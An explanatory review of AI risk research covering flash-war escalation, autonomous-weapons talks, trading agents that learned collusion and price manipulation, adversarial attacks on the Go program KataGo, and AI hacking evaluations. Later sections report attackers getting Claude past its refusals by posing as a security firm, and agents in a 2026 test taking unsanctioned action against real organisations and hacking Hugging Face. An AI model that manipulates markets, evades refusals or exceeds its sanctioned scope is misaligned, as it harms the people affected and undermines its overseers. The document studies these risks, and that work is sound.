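Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, warns of a "flash war", by analogy with the Flash Crash. In this scenario, two hostile militaries station automated systems close to each other. One system mistakes a patrol for an attack and fires, and the other side's system fires back. Each system then responds to the other's fire as it would to any attack, so the exchange continues. Both systems work as their designers intended, but commanders find themselves at war without anyone having decided to start one.

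Speed makes it hard for people to step in, but an exchange between automated weapons grows only if the systems' rules make each response stronger than the last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one side launches a single drone by mistake, and each side then answers every strike within ten seconds with 1.5 times as many drones as the other side has just used. The twelfth response would come within two minutes and be about 130 times the size of the original strike. If each side responded just as fast but with only 0.8 times the force, the twelfth response would be about 7% of the original strike, and the fighting would die out.

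The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a war game in which players commanded forces with many autonomous systems, and reported in 2020 that the speed of these systems had led to unintended escalation. A single game with imagined future weapons shows that this mechanism is plausible, but not how likely it is. War also has no central authority that can halt both sides, as a stock exchange can pause trading for everyone, so each side would have to trust the other to stop.

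Critics reply that the chain of responses would end long before a global catastrophe, because the systems can fire only what people have loaded and placed within range. If each side in the example had 100 drones, the side that made the original mistake would run out at the tenth response, after 100 seconds. The two sides would have launched fewer than 170 drones in total. That could kill many people, but the automated exchange would pause until somebody sent more weapons, giving commanders a chance to end it.

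The supply of drones is less of a limit than it was a few years ago. Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths and consider drone swarms unlikely to cause one soon. They cite a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only 2,000 military attack drones over the following decade. If each drone could kill one person and half of them succeeded, a million deaths would take 2 million drones, about as many as Ukraine built in 2024. Most of those drones needed pilots and had short ranges, though. An attacker would also have to get them to a million people and overcome any defences.

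Maas and colleagues consider nuclear weapons a much more likely route from military AI to global catastrophe. They distinguish deliberate nuclear escalation from three unintended kinds. *Inadvertent* escalation results from wrong information, as nearly happened in 1983. *Accidental* escalation happens without a proper decision, through a combination of human and machine failures. In *catalytic* escalation, a third party provokes a war between two others, for example by attacking one side's command network so that it blames its rival.

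AI could contribute to a nuclear launch without having the authority to order one. It could speed up a conventional war until leaders felt they had to decide before checking the facts. It could also fail in a supporting system, such as the electricity supply to a command centre. Hackers might use it against nuclear command networks, and an attack on equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. A government might also make a rushed decision because it overestimated a rival's AI.

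Nuclear launch, however, remains the step most firmly under human control. Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in automating it. There is also little data for training a system to recognise nuclear targets such as mobile missile launchers. The closest historical precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as "Dead Hand". Officers could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it was designed to launch the country's missiles with only a few people still involved.

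The human barrier is valuable only if leaders can wait. A president with several hours could ask for radar data, call the other government and look for a technical fault, but one with six minutes and a screen showing incoming missiles would be in much the same position as the Patriot crew. The flash war argument is therefore weak as a prediction that machines will escalate a drone skirmish to a nuclear exchange by themselves, but more convincing as a warning that they could leave people too little time to make a sound decision.

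### Weapons talks and promises about nuclear control

No treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also covers weapons such as blinding lasers. The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any member can block one. The UN Secretary-General called for a binding agreement by 2026. The convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was the main opportunity to start negotiating one.

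Most states at the conference initially supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the week. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, supporters gave up the commitment to a treaty but kept the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and both were removed by 3:30.

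The final text commits states only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and leaves that instrument's legal status open. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries will continue talks until 2028.

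Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people will now have to work outside the CCW. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, producing treaties that bind many countries but not the United States or Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their use, but it wouldn't bind some of the countries most able to build them. Three days after the conference, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

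In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control such decisions. Russia joined neither statement. These are political promises that other countries can't easily verify, and a later government could drop them.

The American commitment of 2022 covers actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out, so it extends to at least some of what warning systems do. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could comply with it while relying on an automated warning system whose alerts no officer like Petrov had time to question.

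## Experiments with agents trained in a single domain

Investigators did not blame a learning system for any of the market and infrastructure failures, and people chose the targets for most of the weapons. Those cases therefore provide little evidence about what a narrow agent might work out for itself. Researchers have tested this in simulated markets, where agents learned to collude and manipulate prices without being told to. Others have used games to test how well narrow skill works against opponents who look for weaknesses, and found that even a superhuman Go program did badly against them.

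### Traders that learn to collude

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which two trading programs could profit from private information. Each round introduces a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. Both programs receive its true value and choose how much to buy or sell, but they can't communicate. "Noise traders" place orders for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and another group of investors buys more as the price falls, without trying to work out what the asset is worth. A dealer sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the programs and the noise traders. Heavy buying by the programs raises the price, which reduces their profit on each unit.

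Suppose, with invented numbers, that the asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and that every 1,000 units the programs buy raise the price by $1. Program A's profit depends on both programs' orders:

| | B buys 3,000 units | B buys 4,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| A buys 3,000 units | $18,000 | $15,000 |
| A buys 4,000 units | $20,000 | $16,000 |

Whatever B does, A makes more in that round by buying 4,000. The same is true for B, so two competing traders would each buy 4,000 and make $16,000. If they colluded, each would buy 3,000 and make $18,000, which is 12.5% more.

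The programs had to learn by trial and error whether holding back would pay. Each used *Q-learning*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. An entry *Q*(*s*, *x*) estimates the long-run value of placing order *x* in situation *s*, where the situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible values and 15 possible orders, the table has 46,500 entries. The researchers first filled it with the long-run profit each order would earn if the other program placed its orders at random. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

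new *Q*(*s*, *x*) = (1 − *α*) · old *Q*(*s*, *x*) + *α* · [profit + *ρ* · best *Q* in the next situation].

Dou and colleagues set *α*, the weight on new experience, at 0.01, and *ρ*, the weight on the future, at 0.95. If the old estimate was 100, the trade earned 7, and the best entry for the next situation was also 100, the bracket would equal 102 and the estimate would rise to 100.02. The programs chose orders at random at first, then increasingly chose the order with the highest estimate.

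Each experiment consisted of 1,000 separate sessions, each of which ended only when neither program's strategy had changed for a million rounds. In a market with little noise trading, the programs' profits ended up about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. They earned about 10% more than competing traders would have, at the expense of the investors who ignored the asset's true value. Prices also became less accurate, and the market became less able to absorb orders.

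### Punishment and "artificial stupidity"

In quiet markets, the programs learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy. Each traded cautiously as long as the last price had moved only moderately in response to the asset's value. A larger move suggested that somebody had traded aggressively, and both programs then did the same in the next round, which reduced their profits. In the example above, a program that cheated would gain $2,000 once, then lose $2,000 in every round of punishment, so two such rounds would make cheating unprofitable.

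Dou and colleagues checked this by forcing one trained program to trade aggressively for a single round, which earned it a profit at the other program's expense. In the next round both traded aggressively and earned less than usual, before returning to caution. The researchers also pushed the price with outside orders of various sizes. An order equal to about 0.25% of a program's usual trade had no effect on later behaviour, but orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off reactions of similar strength, as a trigger would. In the most convincing test, the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs, which was the only number that could reveal cheating. The programs then learned no punishments, and their extra profits disappeared.

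In noisy markets, the price reveals little about what the other program did, so trigger strategies can't work. Profits still stayed above the competitive level, because of a learning flaw that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". An aggressive trade loses heavily when noise traders push the price the same way. After enough of these losses, the program's estimate of the trade's value falls so low that it stops choosing the trade and never corrects the estimate. An overestimate doesn't last, because the program keeps repeating a trade that looks excellent until the estimate comes back down. The programs tried each order more than a million times on average while exploring, but with *α* at 0.01 an estimate depends almost entirely on the last few hundred tries.

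Both programs therefore settled on cautious trades, much as if they had agreed to. When the researchers forced one to trade aggressively in this market, the other didn't react. Regulation is difficult because limiting the programs' memory might prevent punishment strategies but could also make the learning flaw worse.

### How much the collusion result proves

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) had already reported the punishment strategy in a simpler setting. Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms and consistently learned to keep them above competitive levels, without communicating. If one program cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when firms' costs differed, when the number of firms changed and when demand was uncertain. Dou and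 colleagues extend it to markets where each trader sees only a price and must infer from it what rivals did. They also identify conditions in which punishment stops working.

Some critics object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement when the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour. The traders earn more than they would by competing, and each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. They concede that the second mechanism might not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' terms. The word matters a good deal in court, since antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, but it matters less for judging the harm narrow agents can do, because other investors lose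 money either way.

The experiments give less clear evidence of how often this would happen in practice. Both programs used the same algorithm with the same settings. An earlier draft by Dou and colleagues reports that this helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. Collusion generally weakened as the researchers added traders, up to nine. The draft also suggests that a more advanced algorithm could disrupt the kind of collusion that depends on the learning flaw, which would make sense if cautious traders are leaving money for a better-trained rival to take.

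Learning also took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds, or roughly eight months to 1,600 years at one round per second. Firms can avoid the wait by training in a simulator, as hedge funds often do, but programs from different firms would then meet for the first time in the real market. A punishment strategy that worked against the programs used in training might fail against unfamiliar ones. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, notes theoretical work in which better forecasts undermine collusion by tempting firms to undercut a cartel when they expect high demand.

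The harm in these simulations was also modest. Some investors got slightly worse prices, which is far less serious than a market crash, let alone a global catastrophe. The experiments show that agents can find a strategy that depends on other agents' reactions without any representation of those agents. The tables contain only prices, asset values and estimates of what each order will earn.

### A trader that learns to manipulate prices

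Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested whether one program, without colluding with others, would learn to move prices for its own benefit, which is illegal in many countries.

Mizuta's artificial market had one stock and 900 simulated investors. They tended to buy when the price was below a fixed "fundamental" value, but they also followed recent trends and acted partly at random. The trading program was a list of 800 instructions, each to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. To find a profitable list, Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It began with 10,000 random lists and ran each in the market. It kept the 400 most profitable, replaced many of the others with combinations of those 400, and changed some of the instructions at random. Over 1,500 generations, it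 ran the market 15 million times.

In the best list, the program began by buying heavily, which drove the price up. Trend-following investors bought in response, so the price kept climbing even after the program slowed its purchases. The program then sold at the higher price. Mizuta had not suggested this strategy or any other.

Mizuta repeated the search as a *backtest*, the usual way of evaluating a trading program. A backtest replays a fixed record of prices, so the program's orders can't change them. The best list now tended to buy because the price was below the fundamental value, which is ordinary investing. A program can learn to manipulate a market only if the market it trains in responds to its trades. Backtesting would therefore have prevented the problem here, but a program that keeps learning on a real exchange could still learn to manipulate prices.

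The winning list received no information about the market and contained no representation of the investors it exploited. The search found manipulation by keeping whatever made money. Training could similarly lead the trading agent described earlier to avoid halts, even though it had no variable for them.

Mizuta ran the full experiment only once, with a single set of simulated investors. The list also fits only one sequence of events and would be useless in any other market, so nobody could deploy it. The experiment shows that a search for profit can produce manipulation even when the builder intends no harm, but not how often this would happen.

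The same reasoning applies to a power grid, because an agent that controls power stations changes the flows it responds to. If its reward included payments for relieving overloaded lines, and its simulator modelled those payments, training could reinforce overloading a line and then collecting the payment for relieving it. A reward for keeping everyone supplied with electricity would not create that incentive. This is an inference from the market experiments, and operators of a real grid might notice the pattern.

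### How weak play beats a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and compete for territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public when the attacks on it began, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses a neural network to pick promising continuations and searches through the positions they lead to. When it searches a few thousand positions per move, it plays much better than any human.

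In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to defeat KataGo, a superhuman Go AI. The attacker repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It therefore learned how KataGo plays rather than how to play Go well.

The game ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while the scoring rules still favoured the attacker. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A hand-written rule against passing too early stopped this attack in all 1,000 test games, so Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the repaired program.

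The new attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them, and the attacker eventually captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

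This attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then raised the search to ten million positions, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker's winning play is terrible by ordinary standards. Amateurs beat the attacker, because anyone who sees the ring closing can rescue the stones. Yet the attacker beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. Skill at Go therefore isn't a single scale, and a program stronger than every human can still lose to an opponent that amateurs beat.

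People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have used the same method against several other leading Go programs.

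### Repairs that new attackers defeated

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring was forming. The old attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested more thorough defences. They began with later versions of KataGo, which had practised on ring positions for longer. They also ran nine rounds of attack and repair, training KataGo against each new attacker and then training the attacker against the repaired KataGo. Finally, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the fault lay in KataGo's design. New attackers beat all of them:

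| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the attackers used some variation of the ring, but the one that beat the December 2023 version used a new strategy. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't take a stone back, because Go forbids repeating an earlier position.

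The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took fairly little computation, and in the nine rounds the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side. But each defence worked only against the attacks it had trained on, and similar attacks still worked. KataGo apparently had to learn each kind of ring almost separately, although humans barely notice the differences between them.

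Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that meets only opponents like itself may rarely reach certain kinds of position, so its judgement of them goes uncorrected. Similarly, the traders in Dou and colleagues' noisy market stopped making aggressive trades and so never corrected their estimates of them. An agent can therefore be highly accurate in situations its own behaviour usually leads to and badly wrong in others. Such errors lost games for the self-play program but earned the traders extra profits.

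### Other games and missing moves

Researchers have found similar weaknesses in agents that play other games, although Go agents may be unusually easy to attack. *Overcooked* is a video game in which players cook together in a cramped kitchen. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes an agent that scored 240 points with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The agent had come to rely on its partner moving around it clockwise, and the two got in each other's way when the partner didn't.

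*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in a two-player game, agents trained against many different opponents were mostly harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent. However, a newly trained attacker still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers the best counterevidence. Its agent learned the online strategy game Generals.io through self-play alone, then led the public rankings for two months and beat the strongest human players. Some of those players presumably looked for weaknesses, but KataGo had been public for about three years before anyone is known to have used the ring against it. Two months at the top of a ranking is therefore better evidence that the agent can beat ordinary opponents than that it could withstand a program built to attack it.

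In all these games, the attackers kept to the rules. People who want to stop a real system can also take away its options by freezing an account, closing a market or cutting a network connection. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) comes closest to testing this. Its agents learned simplified poker and other games by self-play, and an adversary then blocked selected moves. Well-chosen blocks did far more damage than random ones. In one family of poker games, they did 2.2 times as much damage in a version with 50 states and 4.8 times as much in a version with 5,531. The agents didn't recover even when they continued training under attack.

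The poker experiment supports the view that a takeover requires broad knowledge, since an agent that had learned only how to win under normal conditions could fail quickly once opponents removed its options. It is also consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem about changed environments. However, small poker games are weak evidence about much more capable systems. The experiment also doesn't show that the agent failed because it lacked knowledge of the wider world, since more varied practice within the game might have helped.

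### Building a narrow system on purpose

These agents were narrow because they were trained only on a market or a game. Developers might prefer to build narrow systems for safety. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies two ways to do so: training a small network on the desired skill alone, and extracting the skill from a large general network.

In experiments with artificial tasks, Michaud and colleagues found that training on a narrow skill alone sometimes fails. When a difficult skill depends on simpler ones, a network may need a broader range of training examples to learn it. For example, a network might receive a string of zeros and ones and have to say whether the number of ones in six particular positions is odd or even. Looking at only five of those positions gives it no better than chance accuracy, so training has no partial success to build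 on. If the training also includes the same question about the first three positions and about the last three, the network can learn those tasks and combine the answers, because the total is odd exactly when one half has an odd number of ones and the other has an even number.

A developer could extract a skill from a general network by *pruning* it, which means deleting the parts that the skill doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues found that skills often aren't confined to separate parts, so a cut may damage the wanted skill or leave some of an unwanted one behind. Pruning could still work better than *distillation*, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one's answers. Michaud and colleagues also tried extra training that moves the wanted skill into parts that are easier to separate while removing other skills.

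A system sold as narrow may therefore have been derived from a broad network, and a buyer can't assume that all its other abilities are gone. Testing it only on its intended task wouldn't reveal the ones that remain. However, "broad" here means broader than the target skill, and that needn't involve any facts about people or institutions. KataGo became superhuman at Go by training on Go alone, and Dou and colleagues' trading agents learned to punish one another from three numbers. The artificial tasks show that some narrow skills need wider training, but not which dangerous skills do.

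### From simulations to real systems

The market results would carry over to real systems only if the harmful strategy increased the agent's reward, the environment reacted to the agent, and the agent had enough attempts to find the strategy. Trading firms can easily supply a profit target and millions of simulated trades, but whether the simulated market would react realistically is much less certain. Mizuta's simulated investors followed fixed formulas and would have fallen for the same trick every time, whereas real investors learn and regulators examine suspicious trades. A strategy may also exploit a mistake in the simulator and fail in the real market.

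The design of these experiments also limits the harm an agent can do. An agent that can only buy and sell simulated shares cannot discover a strategy that kills anyone. The results support the claim that narrow agents can find damaging strategies within their own domains, so the danger in practice depends on what their actions can affect.

The conditions of the Go experiments favoured the attackers in some ways. They could consult a copy of KataGo's network as often as they liked, and KataGo didn't learn during the games. The main ring attacker needed computation equal to more than 2,200 days on a single V100, a powerful graphics chip. People defending a market or network against a fast attack would have neither a copy of the attacking system nor that much time. Their task would be easier if the system ran for months, or if someone had already found its weakness, since one person can learn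 a trick and teach it to others. Brittleness is therefore more reassuring about a takeover, which would have to withstand years of resistance, than about damage done within an hour.

In other ways, it should have been easy to build a reliable agent for Go, because the rules never change, both players see the whole board and each turn allows only a limited number of moves. Tseng and colleagues argue that if developers can't make a strongly superhuman Go program robust, they will probably find robustness harder to achieve in open-ended settings. Operators of real systems can add safeguards that KataGo lacked, such as fixed limits on orders or a person with independent information.

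Brittleness can itself cause harm when people depend on what the agent runs. An enemy could learn which patterns make a weapon misidentify its target, and a storm could put a grid controller in a situation as unfamiliar as the ring was to KataGo. An operator who relied on the agent's confidence might get no warning. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the KataGo researchers' website, reports that the program still confidently predicted victory many moves after its position had become hopeless.

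## Specialised and general AI systems in cyber operations

Skill at hacking can hurt people, unlike KataGo's skill at Go. Both specialised programs and general language models have hacked computers for years, so their records help show whether a dangerous ability in one domain requires broad training.

A hacker first has to find a flaw in some software, then write an *exploit*, which uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner doesn't want. Breaking into one machine in a large network is only the start of a long operation. Some operations also involve dealing with people, such as persuading an employee to reveal a password or anticipating what the security staff will do.

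Needing broad training is different from needing broad knowledge during an attack. A model might have to train on much of the internet to become good at hacking, yet use only its knowledge of software once it is inside a network.

### Specialised hackers

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, the first hacking tournament only for machines. More than 100 teams entered, and seven systems reached the final, which ran on a purpose-built network with no internet connection. The systems looked for flaws in unfamiliar programs, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies. They also had to keep their programs running, so a repair that broke something could lose more points than it saved. According to Communications of the ACM, the winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042 points, less than 11% above the last-place score.

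Mayhem then played against 14 of the best human teams at DEF CON, a hacking conference. It finished last with 72,047 points, according to the organisers' final scores (Legitimate Business Syndicate, 2016). It was 37% behind the winners but only 2% behind the next team, and it overtook human teams many times during the game.

Mayhem analysed programs without a language model and contained no information about banks, companies or people. It could still find and exploit flaws almost as well as an elite team, at least in programs written for a contest.

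Researchers have used reinforcement learning mainly for another part of the job, finding a route through a network. In CyberBattleSim, a simulator that Microsoft released in 2021, an agent chooses moves from a list and earns a reward for taking over valuable machines. The designers write every flaw into the simulator, so the agent can learn a good order of attack but can't discover new flaws. Microsoft kept the simulation abstract partly so that nobody could use the trained agents against real networks.

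More recently, developers have trained language models for security work. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one such model with leading general models at judging whether a piece of code contains a flaw. On code written in C, four of six general models reported at least 95% of the real flaws, but no more than 58% of their reports were correct, because they labelled nearly everything as flawed. Over the whole test, the specialised model had the best score combining these two measures, 0.873 out of 1, and generated about an eighteenth as much text per answer as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. However, the developers were testing their own model, and judging a piece of code is much easier than breaking into a network.

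### The 2025 AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, describes the entrants as fully autonomous systems that used large language models to find and repair flaws.

According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the finalists found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's published results give higher rates, 86% found and 68% repaired, which would fit the same counts if the total were 63. In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%.

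Adding language models can't alone explain that improvement, because the semifinalists had them too. The finalists spent $359,000 in total, only $82,000 of it on language models. Conventional program analysis, the kind Mayhem did, presumably accounted for much of the rest. The clearest change since 2016 was that the systems could handle ordinary source code, which is full of names, comments and documentation written for people. A language model can use these as clues.

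A finalist's system was narrow as a whole, since it only found and repaired flaws. But one of its components had learned from an enormous range of text, and an inspector who looked only at what the system did could easily miss this.

### General models on the attack

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used its general model, Claude, to spy on companies and government agencies. The group attacked about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The attackers got around Claude's refusals by pretending to work for a legitimate security company. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic published few details that outsiders could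 check.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares real attacks involving AI with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Its results cast doubt on the assumption that a group's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques it uses, shows how dangerous it is. These results make sense if a model can supply skills that the group lacks.

Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and restricted access to it. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes it as a general-purpose language model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

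*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, examined the public evidence for Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure skill at writing exploits. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

The evidence was less clear on whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving selected organisations up to $100 million in free use of its models, and with that much spending, older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.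 Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in judging their severity and raising fewer false alarms.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whole operations in *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model must break through without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

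| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for the two older ranges come from earlier AI Security Institute tests, and those for Zero Energy come from the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is considerably harder than The Last Ones because it has stronger security and its designers didn't plant a way in. The institute spent five months building it, and OpenAI's two Astra models solved it the first time they tried. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra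 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits of the test. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The network had automatic defences but no security team, so the test couldn't show whether the models would have avoided detection or kept their access.

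Evidence from real software supports the same conclusion as the simulations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside tester Irregular, describes the model finding and exploiting flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices.

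### Which parts of an operation need breadth

Specialised systems are most competitive with general ones at finding software flaws. Mayhem found flaws without any broad training, and Mythos Preview's modest result on curl suggests that the strongest general models add little where other tools have already searched thoroughly.

General models have a clearer lead in exploiting flaws in modern software. Mayhem, a narrow system, wrote exploits, but that was ten years ago and in much simpler programs. Narrow systems may catch up, because a computer can often check whether an exploit has worked, which makes the task well suited to reinforcement learning, as winning at Go was.

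Weaker models seem to fall further behind on long operations than on short tasks. The AI Security Institute compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but on The Last Ones, a long operation, it only matched a model almost seven months older. The institute could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. All the models were general, so the comparison can't show that long operations require broad knowledge.

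The Zero Energy results don't settle this either. GPT-5.6 Sol, also a general model, failed every attempt, so breadth alone isn't enough. The Astra models may have benefited from broad training in programming and research, since the institute saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools. But the network had no real users, security team or internet connection, so the models dealt only with software. A specialised system that understood software equally well might have done the same, although nobody has publicly demonstrated one.

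The two kinds of system should differ most in how well they handle people, because Mayhem couldn't write an email, but the ranges barely test this ability. Two incidents in July 2026 give some evidence of how general agents behave outside a simulation. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, agents in a routine hacking test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute had given them internet access and turned off some safety filters. OpenAI's models also inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner.

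These agents reached further than their operators intended, which a system confined to CyberBattleSim's list of moves couldn't do. But briefly escaping a test is much easier than holding out against people who have noticed and are fighting back. An attack can also do enormous damage without having to deal with people, as NotPetya did once its makers had worked out how to deliver it.

### How much help small models received

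If small, cheap models can hack as well as Mythos Preview, dangerous skill may need much less training than the general models suggest. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reports that small open-weight models "recovered much of the same analysis" when given the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Fort works for AISLE, a company that sells AI security systems, and concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, also points to an analysis of a smaller model. He calls the model "just as good" but says it needs more support from its user.

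The small models in Fort's test had a great deal of help because somebody had already isolated the relevant code. *Needles and haystacks*, by the code-scanning company Semgrep, describes how models performed with less help. Semgrep gave several models an entire file containing one of the flaws, and none found it. When the models received only the faulty function, they came closer, but none found the main problem reliably. They succeeded reliably only when they were given a precise description of how the flaw worked.

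False alarms are another problem. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of Fort's results, counted correct answers in all 18 trials on flawed code but false alarms in 12 of 18 on safe code. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model with those rates would flag all ten along with about 6,660 safe ones, so about one report in 667 would be right. An attacker could automatically discard the false reports by trying to exploit each one, but exploiting flaws is the skill at which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead.

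Software can help point a model at the right code. A *harness* is the program around a model that selects what it reads, runs its tools and checks its answers. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) found that a better harness sharply increased the number of important flaws that weaker models found but barely helped the strongest ones. *HoF-Bench* (2026) uses a harness to test ten inexpensive models on 95 real flaws that AI systems had discovered. It runs each model up to four times and counts a flaw as found if any run finds it. This tests small models more fairly than telling them where the flaw is, although repeated runs also produce more false alarms.

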